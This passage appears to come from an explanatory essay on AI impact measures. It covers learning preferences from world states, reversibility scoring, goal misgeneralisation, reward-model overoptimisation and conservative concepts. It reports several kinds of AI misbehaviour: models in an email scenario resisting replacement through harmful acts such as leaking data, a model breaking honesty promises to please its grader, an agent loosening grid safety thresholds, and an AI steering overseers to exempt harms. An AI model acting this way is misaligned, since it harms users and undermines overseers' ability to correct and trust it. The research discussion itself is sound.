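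The last row shows the method's main weakness. Alice's route never took her near the vase, so it would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, and the robot learned nothing from finding it whole. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then considered starting points from which she would have had to pass the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

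People value some things that they did nothing to create, such as the oxygen in the atmosphere, an example given by Shah and colleagues. A household robot is unlikely to affect the oxygen, but a much more capable system might. The method can also mistake a lack of time for a preference. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The state of the room is therefore poor evidence of how clean he would like it to be.

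The original algorithm needed a complete model of its small worlds and a hand-written list of features, one of which was the number of broken vases. The 2021 work replaced much of this with neural networks. One network learns to describe states, and others learn to predict which action and earlier state came before the present one. The algorithm simulates a past that ends in the observed state, then simulates forwards from the start of that past using its current estimate of the person's preferences. If it estimates that the person wants the vase broken, the forward simulation breaks it while the backward one keeps it whole. The algorithm then reduces the reward for broken vases until the two simulations match.

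With hand-written features, this version behaved as desired in every grid world where the exact algorithm did. The researchers then tested it on simulated bodies, where it had to infer a skill from a few snapshots. From one snapshot of a two-legged runner balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell. When it learned to run forwards from ten snapshots, it scored about 6,900, compared with 13,200 for an agent trained on the true reward.

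A much simpler method that only rewarded the agent for staying similar to the snapshots did nearly as well at running forwards and clearly better at running backwards. Only the full algorithm reproduced the balancing skill. These tests show that a single state can contain a lot of information about what produced it, but they did not measure side effects. The researchers found the networks that simulated backwards in time hard to train and limited them to ten steps, whereas the evidence that a family cares about its vase may have built up over years. They also assumed that one person had arranged everything. The state of a shared kitchen may reflect a compromise that none of its users would have chosen.

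### Telling before from after

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains how an agent can use the order of events to learn which changes are hard to undo, with examples similar to a shattering glass and a bouncing ball. Viewers can tell when a film of the glass is running backwards because the glass is always whole before it breaks, but a film of the ball looks plausible in either direction because the ball goes down and comes back up.

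In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) recorded an agent's observations, picked pairs that were close together in time, shuffled each pair and trained a neural network to tell which came first. The recording shows the correct order, so no one has to label the pairs. The network's output is used to give each action a reversibility score, which is the estimated chance that the state before the action will also turn up after the state it led to. The score is close to 0 for breaking a glass and about 0.5 for dropping a ball.

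Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that an agent's chance of returning to its earlier state is at most twice this score. A score of 0.05 means the agent, behaving as it did in the recordings, would return at most 10% of the time. But the score may be low only because the agent never tried to return. If an agent always walks from the hall to the kitchen and ends its day there, the network may classify entering the kitchen as irreversible.

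Some randomness in the agent's behaviour helps. If the agent takes every available action with probability at least ρ, and some sequence of K actions would undo a change, then the change scores at least ρ^K / 2. For an agent that picks among four moves at random, this minimum is about 0.008 if the change takes three moves to undo, and about 3 in 100 billion if it takes 17. A low score could therefore mean that a change is permanent or just that it takes many actions to undo.

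The researchers used the score both as a penalty and as a veto. In one test, an agent could reach its goal by a stone path or by a shorter route over grass, which its steps would spoil. With the penalty, it learned to keep to the path. With a veto trained on recordings of random movement, it never spoiled any grass during training, but it learned more slowly.

They also tried the penalty in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. An agent with the penalty learned faster than one without it and solved nearly all of 1,000 levels. Ferret estimated that about half of Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible push. The agent must therefore have made such pushes despite the penalty, whereas a veto that worked perfectly would have made those levels impossible.

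*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) criticised the method because it depends on the agent's habits, looks only at pairs within a fixed period, and applies one threshold to every action. Their alternative records whether the agent returns to a state within a set number of steps after each action, and keeps a running average. It still counts an action as irreversible if the agent could have gone back but chose not to.

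Their system also returned the agent to its previous state whenever an action turned out much worse than expected. It cut falls in a cliff-walking game by over 99.8%, but further tests showed that most of the benefit came from this rollback. Rollback is possible in a simulator, but a robot can't return to the moment before it broke a vase. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a use better suited to physical robots, in which a learned classifier detects that the agent is in a state it can't get out of, and the agent then asks a person for help.

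### An omelette, a vase and something new

These measures would treat the same three events quite differently.

| Evidence the agent learned from | Breaking eggs for an omelette | Breaking a vase | Altering an unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of several tasks | Allowed if a demonstrator did it | Forbidden if demonstrators went out of their way to avoid it | Undetermined |
| Whitelist of ordinary changes | Allowed if the list includes it | Penalised | Penalised if the agent notices that the object is new |
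| How people have arranged the room | Allowed if there are signs that people do it | Penalised if people had chances to break it | Penalised on the same evidence, if the agent's features include the object |
| The order of events | Penalised as irreversible | Penalised if the recordings included breakages | Unpredictable |

A robot might infer from eggshells in the bin that its owners break eggs on purpose, much as the agent in the train world learned from the missing battery. A whitelist can permit broken eggs too, but it doesn't depend on the reason for a change, so it would also permit the robot to knock a box of eggs off the counter. A model trained on the order of events treats the eggs and the vase alike, because neither can be put back together. The robot can still cook if the designers use the model's score as a penalty and the reward for the omelette outweighs it.

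The vase is the easiest case, though each method needs a different kind of history. The robot that learns from the room needs people to have walked past the vase without breaking it. The model of event order can learn that shards never turn back into a vase only if something like a vase has broken in its recordings.

Suppose a laboratory asks the robot to clean around an incubator full of living cells, an unfamiliar object that the robot could unplug to reach the floor. A whitelist is the most cautious measure here, provided the agent doesn't mistake the incubator for a fridge or classify unplugging as a change it already knows to be harmless. Demonstrations from a kitchen don't show whether unplugging the incubator is acceptable. If the model of event order can't predict whether an unplugged incubator comes before or after a working one, it may give each order a 50% chance, the same score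 it gives to a bouncing ball. The agent would then treat its own ignorance as evidence that the change is easy to undo.

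## Which measure training leaves in the agent

Designers can score a proposed change with any of these measures, hand-written or learned, but an agent they train with the measure cannot run it directly. Training only makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the rule about change that the agent ends up with, its acquired measure, can differ from the measure used to score its behaviour.

Suppose the designers of an agent that tidies files on people's computers subtract 10 points whenever it deletes a file that its user wanted. After each such deletion, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network to make similar actions less likely in similar situations, but what counts as similar depends on the network. The penalty affects the agent only through the numbers it returns in training. If one line of the formula penalises overwriting a backup, but no training computer had a backup,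 that line always returned zero, and training would have produced the same agent without it.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described this gap in general terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would score the same in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, where it went would depend on which of the two it had learned.

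"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses "inner alignment" for the problem of making a system's learned objective match its training objective, which is separate from outer alignment, the problem of making the training objective match what the designers want. The paper analyses systems that search internally for plans to meet an objective. The measure an agent acquires may be such an objective, or it may be only a set of habits.

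### Five rules with the same training record

Suppose the training computers contain only two kinds of file. The wanted files are documents the user edited in the past week and has no other copies of. The others are old duplicates. The agent has a delete command that works on any file and a clean-up command that removes only old duplicates. The grader, a program that scores each run, checks the folder against a list of the files the user wanted.

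An agent can get a perfect score by following any of the five rules below, since each of them permits clearing out the duplicates and forbids deleting the documents. They differ in three new situations:

- The agent could save space by overwriting a year-old backup on another drive, which holds the only copies of some photographs.
- It could cancel a paid photo-editing service that the user still wants but could renew at any time.
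- It could use the delete command on a worthless error log that a program wrote this morning.

| Rule the agent might acquire | Overwrite the only backup | Cancel the paid service | Delete today's worthless log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the delete command | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Leave recently edited files alone | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Keep everything recoverable | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
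| Avoid what the user would object to | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Avoid what the grader checks | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the rule about the user's objections gives the right answer in all three cases. An agent that avoids the delete command gets all three wrong, and so does one that protects recent files. These two would treat a three-year-old tax return differently, because the second would delete it. An agent that avoids only what the grader checks would handle the log correctly but overwrite the photographs. A designer who tested it only on the log might mistake it for an agent that follows the rule about the user's objections.

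More training on the same kinds of file would not help, because all five rules already have perfect scores. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a formal version of this point, a lemma that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may learn the wrong one.

### Experiments on goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave early demonstrations of this kind of failure in games. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In their version of the platform game CoinRun, the agent earned reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally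 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The score alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, the agent's score could look like partial success. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava on its way to the right.

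Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of one agent can learn different goals. Their agents had a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses moves and learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave its highest estimates for positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials, although the critic rated the far side lower. An agent trained with an impact penalty might similarly estimate danger by one rule and act on another.

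In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stressed that this can happen even when every score in training is correct. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and lost more and more points. It could observe these losses but had not learned to respond to them.

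Another of their examples resembles a side effect. An agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down almost every tree and then earned close to nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. The agent's own improvement, not a change to the environment or the reward, had put it in a situation that its earlier experience did not cover.

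Their third example involves asking questions, which several proposals for limiting impact rely on. They showed Gopher, a language model, ten example conversations in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then did a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned to ask at least one question, but the intended rule was to ask only when it lacked information.

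### What might favour one rule over another

When several rules fit the training equally well, something other than the scores must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that are rewarded more often. This is a plausible reading of their results, though they did not test it directly. It would be a problem for the file agent, which might learn to judge an action by the command's name instead of by whether the user would object. The name is part of the action, while predicting an objection takes some understanding of the user.

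But it is hard to tell in advance what a network will find simple. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used the same learning algorithm to train agents in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more. Neither result could have been predicted from the descriptions "yellow" and "line".

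Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) suggested further influences in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* but did not test them. A single general motive may take up fewer of a network's parameters than many specific ones, which would favour a rule about users' objections. Rules that are quick to compute may also have an advantage, which would favour a list of commands. The paper gives no way to work out which influence would be stronger.

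There is better evidence that the frequency of each cue matters. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agents by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. If revealing cases are much rarer than that, they may have little effect on training. Suppose one training case in 1,000 contains an old file that the user wanted. An agent that protects only recent files loses 10 points in that case, but its average score falls by only 0.01.

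*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for a high average score can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the cases that would reveal it are rare enough. The paper instead proposes training to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. In the example, the regret in the rare case is 10 points however rarely it occurs. The paper proves that this approach is robust, and in its experiments agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often, though still sometimes. The method can only use situations that the training environment can produce, so it would not help with backups if no simulated computer could have one.

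A language model also starts with knowledge from pretraining on huge amounts of text, including what a backup is for and why someone might be upset to lose their photographs. This knowledge could make the rule about users' objections as easy to learn as the rule about commands, but that is conjecture, and in Kovalenko and Redchych's small models, caution was still tied to tool names. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives evidence that pretraining matters in ways that are hard to predict. Researchers took copies of a model from different points in its pretraining and trained them on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly as pretraining went on.

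The measure an agent learns also depends on which mistakes its designers penalise. If they penalise harmful deletions but never leaving junk behind, then "delete nothing" fits the training too. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team ran into this problem in 2026 when it tried to teach a model to ask for clarification of vague requests. Each training example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask about everything, even "What is 1+1?". The team attributed this to too many examples of the form "if X then Y", which teach a model to always do Y. For the file agent, the remedy would be to include plenty of cases in which it should delete a file without hesitating.

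The grader's mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent earns a point for each file it removes, and the grader's list of files to keep omits ten that the user wanted. An agent that respects the user's wishes leaves those ten alone and scores ten points less than one that avoids only what the grader checks. Training then favours the wrong rule. Mallen and Shlegeris made the general point that when the reward is flawed, the motives designers intended do not score best.

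### Evidence that models learn what the grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models learn to follow the grader. A model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader and developers agree. The researchers therefore gave models beliefs in which the two disagree. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.

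The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They then gave each version a coding task in which it could keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the work.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
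| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on what it believed about the grader. In coding tests where the preferences concerned only style, the model also sided with the grader more often as the run went on, while the influence of other authorities changed little. These are the clearest experimental signs that training can produce something like the last rule in the file-agent table. But the tests did not involve side effects, and safety training might have changed the result.

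Højmark and colleagues warned that adding more varied training cases may not remove this rule. An agent that correctly anticipates the grader also scores high in the new cases. Cases with backups would teach the file agent to protect backups whenever it expects a grader to check them.

### Predicting and steering the acquired rule

Brown and Young tried to predict what an agent would pursue from its training history. They trained 298 agents, each to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been a goal. In an analysis of 108 of the agents, a single score for each object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

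Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Brown and Young's method explains this by simulating how training changes ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Suppose the values an agent gives to a goal's colour and shape must add up to 10 for it to pursue the goal reliably, and that it learns shapes four times as fast as colours. Training on a red cross raises the value of crosses to 8 and of red to 2. If the second goal is a black cross, the shape already supplies 8 of the 10. The missing 2 are split in the same proportion, so black gains only 0.4, compared with 2 if the agent had trained only on black crosses.

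The method still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training when it was fitted only to agents with one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences. The experiments used a single type of network in one kind of maze, with one training run for each history. If the same pattern held for the file agent, an early habit of avoiding the delete command would leave it little reason to learn about recoverability later, because the habit would already prevent most of the penalties.

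Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, directly steered which rule a model learned. They trained two copies of a language model on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the conversations were identical, the documents determined which reason each copy learned.

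They then tried this on a more serious problem, putting models in charge of a company's email, letting them discover that they might be replaced, and giving them chances to prevent it through harmful acts such as leaking confidential data. Training first on documents about the intended principles and then on ordinary conversations cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, far more than either step did alone. For the file agent, designers could try documents explaining that it spares recent files because their owners would miss them, though Li and colleagues did not test this kind of side effect.

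Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), stories about AIs that behaved well or badly affected a model's answers to questions much like the stories. But after training in reasoning, the model behaved about the same as an agent whichever stories it had read. The results may differ because Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the behaviour the documents explained, whereas OpenAI followed its stories with mathematics and coding. Google DeepMind got improvements with documents like Li and colleagues', but only after weeks of failure. Its early models could list the traits they were supposed to have before they reliably showed them.

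*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions that accompany the training examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that if an instruction asks for an unwanted trait during training, the model is less likely to show the trait once the instruction is removed. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely stopped bad behaviour from spreading beyond three narrow sets of training examples. Designers who knew that their grader missed some wanted files could tell the file agent during training that it may delete anything the grader does not list. Deleting those files would then count as following instructions, which might keep the agent from learning to disregard its user. The paper has no results on file deletion, so this too is a conjecture.

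Designers may also be able to predict how far a learned behaviour will spread. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five language models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a single line, even across different models. Changing common settings such as the learning rate mostly moved a model along the line, so less spread to other subjects usually came with weaker learning in the original one. Training only the last three layers of the network made the line less steep, but for flattery the choice of layers made little difference. Designers would want caution to spread as widely as possible, and these experiments do not show whether caution follows the same pattern.

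To find out which rule an existing agent has, designers need cases where the rules would lead to different actions. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that ordinary behaviour is often too ambiguous for this, and recommends also using deliberate interventions and evidence from the model's internal workings. An intervention on the file agent might change only the date on a file. If the agent then deletes a file it would otherwise have kept, the date influenced its choice, even if the agent gives a different reason.

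### Whether an impact penalty can fix the wrong objective

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned objectives, doubted that an impact penalty could correct a learned objective that had gone wrong. Designers normally put the penalty into the training score, so it does not address the problem of an agent that has learned to pursue something other than that score. He allowed that a penalty might change training enough to make an aligned agent the easiest one to find, but thought it would be very hard to know whether that had happened.

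Hubinger also considered checking the trained agent's internal workings for a rule that limits impact. This would address the right problem, but he thought it more promising to look for signs that the agent accepts correction. He did see a use for the mathematics of attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how an action changes what an agent could achieve for various goals. He wanted to use it to test whether an AI's problem-solving ability is value-neutral, meaning that it serves some goals no better than others:

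non-neutrality = standard deviation, over goals, of (value achieved with the AI's help − value achieved by doing nothing)

Suppose one AI can raise each of three goals by 4 points, while another can raise the first by 10 and the others by 1. The average gain is 4 in both cases, so an average like AUP's does not distinguish them. The standard deviation is 0 for the first AI and about 4.2 for the second. Even if the second AI were trying to help with all three goals, it would gradually shift the world towards the one it served best. It might serve that goal best because the goal is easy to measure.

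The test would require separating an AI's problem-solving ability from its objective, which Rohin Shah did not expect anyone to be able to do cleanly. Another difficulty raised in the discussion of Hubinger's proposal is that no AI can make progress on some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, so including them would make even a perfectly neutral AI look biased. The proposal would also not settle the file agent's choice of rule, since it tests how well an AI can serve different goals, not which goal it has.

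Matthew Barnett argued that designers can't say which rule is correct without assuming something about human values. He imagined a spacecraft that trains on landing pads that are all painted red and surrounded by flags. On its first real mission, it finds a crater that someone has painted red. People would say that the flags mark a landing pad and the paint does not, but both rules fit the training, and "red" may well be the simpler one. Choosing the flags therefore requires information about what people want that the training scores did not contain.

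Alex Turner replied that people should be more careful about concluding that a problem requires information about values, because a different framing might produce the behaviour they want without it. He argued that building an AI that does only small things should not require a full account of human values, even if it seems at first that designers must list everything they dislike.

The file agent gives each of them some support. The rule "keep everything recoverable" makes no reference to what users want, and it protects the photographs, the most serious loss in the example. But it also allows the agent to cancel the service and stops it from deleting the log, and correcting those two errors takes knowledge of the user. Turner's reply also leaves open how to make an agent learn the recoverability rule when four others fit its training equally well. By 2021 he had become less hopeful himself,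 telling AXRP that limiting an AI's impact while it pursues an imperfect goal "doesn't engage with issues like inner alignment".

These doubts apply to a penalty that shapes the agent in training and then disappears. In the discussion of Barnett's argument, one reader described a spacecraft whose designers had written a rule against landing on anything blue, to protect astronauts in blue suits. If nothing in training was blue, the spacecraft would learn nothing from the rule. But it could still use the rule when choosing a manoeuvre, by predicting what its camera would show afterwards, running the rule on that prediction, and shutting down if the result was negative. This would protect the astronauts if the predictions were accurate and the planner did not find a manoeuvre that the rule scored wrongly.

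## Why a learned measure may fail in new situations

Suppose the file agent's training went fairly well. It learned to keep everything recoverable, the rule that would have saved the photographs, and it checks every plan against this rule before acting. The rule can still fail after training, because the agent may meet new kinds of object, gain new actions, learn more about how the world works, or search harder for plans. On Arbital, Christiano mainly had in mind the change from a weak agent to a smarter one, which could involve several of these at once.

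### New kinds of object

In training, every file that a program had generated, such as a thumbnail image, could be generated again, so the agent learned to treat such files as recoverable. On a company's server, it finds an encryption key that a program generated. It deletes the key to save space, and its learned measure counts the deletion as reversible. But running the program again would produce a different key, and the customer records encrypted with the old one would stay unreadable.

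In training, the features "a program made this" and "this is replaceable" always occurred together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when such features stop occurring together. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together. Once surgeons learned to transplant hearts, a police AI using the old definition would arrest them for killing their patients. The paper argues that every concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features that can separate in this way.

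They also describe a medical classifier that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs but had learned to detect the chest drain, a tube doctors use to treat the condition. It was therefore useless for finding patients who still needed treatment. An objection predictor could make a similar mistake if most of its examples of harm came from incidents that someone had already noticed and begun to repair.

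### New actions

An agent can also gain new actions while its surroundings stay the same. Suppose an update lets the file agent change the settings of the backup service, which keeps old versions of each file for 90 days. Shortening that period to one day would free a lot of space. The change deletes no current files, and it doesn't remove the old versions immediately. An agent that learned about recoverability from commands with immediate effects might approve the change, although nearly all the old versions will be gone by the next day.

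A few new actions can make most plans unfamiliar. An agent trained with five commands can form 625 four-step plans. If it gains three more commands, it can form 4,096, and 85% of these include at least one command it never had in training. Designers could test each new command separately, but they would miss any harm that comes from combining them.

Designers could also train the agent to leave the backup settings alone. Arbital warns that after they block one harmful plan, the best remaining plan may be a similar one that the fix doesn't cover. For example, the file agent might move the old versions to cheaper storage that is automatically erased every week.

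Some new actions affect the people who judge the agent. An agent that gains access to email could ask its user "May I clear out some clutter?" and treat a yes as permission for much more. Arbital raises a similar concern about an AI whose programmers can exempt particular consequences from its impact penalty. Such an AI would have a reason to look for harmful consequences that the programmers would approve by mistake, or to influence them to give it tasks with less impact.

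### A richer model of the world

An agent that learns more about the world may discover that its actions affect far more than it thought. Suppose its measure counts the items on a company's network that a plan affects, compared with doing nothing, and the penalty strength λ is 0.004. The agent's early model of the network has 1,000 items and few connections between them. Later it learns that every operation draws power, warms the machines and slightly delays everything else, so any action affects all 1,000 items.

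| Plan | Task reward | Items affected, early model | Score, early model | Items affected, later model | Score, later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old duplicates | 5 | 3 | 4.99 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Wipe the server | 7 | 900 | 3.40 | 1,000 | 3.00 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the early model, the agent deletes the duplicates. With the later model, the penalty is 4 for either plan, so the agent wipes the server, which earns more task reward. Raising λ above 0.007 would prevent this, but the agent would then do nothing. In Yudkowsky's version of this case, where the agent learns more physics, the penalty might stop working only after the agent had become too intelligent to shut down.

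Writing the formula by hand does not prevent this if the agent computes it over a learned model of the world. The designers fixed the instruction to count affected items, but the agent's model determines what the items are and what affects them. A formula for recoverability has the same problem. If the agent learns that no operation returns a disk to exactly its earlier physical state, every action counts as irreversible and the penalty no longer distinguishes between actions. If it learns that forensic software can often reconstruct deleted files, it may conclude that almost any deletion is harmless. Arbital gives another example, in which a measure based on the movement of atoms falls to zero once the AI decides that the world contains only quarks.

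Yudkowsky considered a measure of the distance between outcomes that would work in any model the AI might adopt, whether the model described chess moves, atoms or quantum fields. He said this already sounded far from trivial, and such a measure would not solve the problems of offsetting and of freezing the world.

An objection predictor might cope better with this kind of change. If it reads a plain description such as "wipe the server", its prediction need not depend on what the agent knows about heat and power, and people don't object to slightly warmer machines. But if the designers trained it to read the agent's internal representations, further training of the agent could change what those representations mean.

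More knowledge can also make an agent safer by filling gaps in its model. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, describe a robot truck that leaks oil, which blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Planning algorithms could protect the animals only because the designers had included oil contamination in the model. A large model learned from data might represent many side effects that the person setting the goal never considered.

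### A stronger search for plans

A stronger search can defeat a measure even if the objects, the actions and the agent's knowledge all stay the same. Suppose that every plan the agent considers does 5 points of harm, and that the measure's errors follow a standard normal distribution, so they average zero and about two thirds are within 1 point of zero. The agent picks the plan with the lowest measured harm, and a veto blocks that plan if its measured harm is above 2.

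| Plans compared | Average underrating of the chosen plan | Its average measured harm | Chance that it passes the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.46 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.76 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.15 | Over 99.9% |

The measure is equally accurate in every row, and designers who tested it on randomly chosen plans would find no bias. The bias comes from the search, which picks the plan whose impact the measure underrates most, even if the agent doesn't know that the measure is wrong.

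Real plans differ in how much harm they do, so a search will also find some that really are safer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case, provided the true values and the errors are both normal and independent:

share of the apparent advantage that is real = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

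If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. If both standard deviations are 1, the best-looking of 1,000 plans would seem about 4.6 points safer than average but would really be about 2.3 points safer. Searching through more plans would still improve safety, but by less than the measured gain.

In their experiments, however, searching too hard made the results worse. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores. At first, the large model's scores for these answers rose too. With further optimisation, the smaller models' scores kept rising while the large model's scores fell.

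One way they optimised was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The true score, meaning the large model's, followed this formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true score would peak at about 150 answers and return to its starting level at about 24 million. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

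Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to selection pushing answers outside the range that the reward model was trained on. Independent random errors cannot explain it. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. An impact measure could fail in the same way. If plans that touched fewer files did less harm in training, a hard search for the plan that touches the fewest files might find one that deletes only the encryption key.

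Three papers from 2026 support this explanation. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes the same rise and fall, and links the fall to unusual answers that appear only when n is large. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of such selection methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* calculates the pattern exactly for a toy system with five possible outputs, where the flawed score overrates two rare, bad ones. As n increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the search concentrates on one of the bad outputs. A designer who tested only small values of n would not see the fall.

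More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searched up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The highest true score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases that square root by only about 40%. They compared the process to choosing among independent normal variables using imperfect information, much as the agent does in the example above.

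None of these experiments tested an impact measure, and in all of them a mistake led only to a bad answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analysed what could happen with higher stakes, using the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and loses reward for outages. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but risks a catastrophic blackout.

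They proved that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because an agent needs competence to do that much damage. However, their main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Their conclusion may not apply to a model that can generalise more widely from a few examples.

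All these results concern an optimiser working against a score. An agent that is careful only by habit does not search for plans that its caution does not cover, though it can still misjudge new objects and actions.

### Refusing what is unfamiliar

Designers could make an agent refuse any change unlike those it saw in training. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, calls this approach learning "conservative concepts". Its example is a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples. If the system's concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make tiny, useless ones because they are cheap to make. If the concept is too narrow, only the 10,000 originals count as screwdrivers, so nothing new the system makes could qualify. The agenda leaves open what a reasonable concept between these extremes would be,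 and whether "conservative" has a single natural meaning here.

A file agent with a narrow concept would leave the encryption key alone, but it would also leave a worthless duplicate in a video format it had never encountered. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 unfamiliar changes, of which 20 are harmful. A detector scores each change by how much it differs from the training examples. The scores are normally distributed in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless changes and 2 for harmful ones. The agent refuses every change that scores above a cutoff.

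| Cutoff | Harmful changes it makes | Harmless changes it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 | 3 | 155 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 490 |

Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, designers would need a detector that separates the two groups better.

### Asking when the data leave a question open

Asking a person can turn some of those refusals into useful work. To save people's time, the agent should ask only when its training has not settled the answer. Taylor and colleagues retold a story about a neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to judge brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would notice it had seen no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them.

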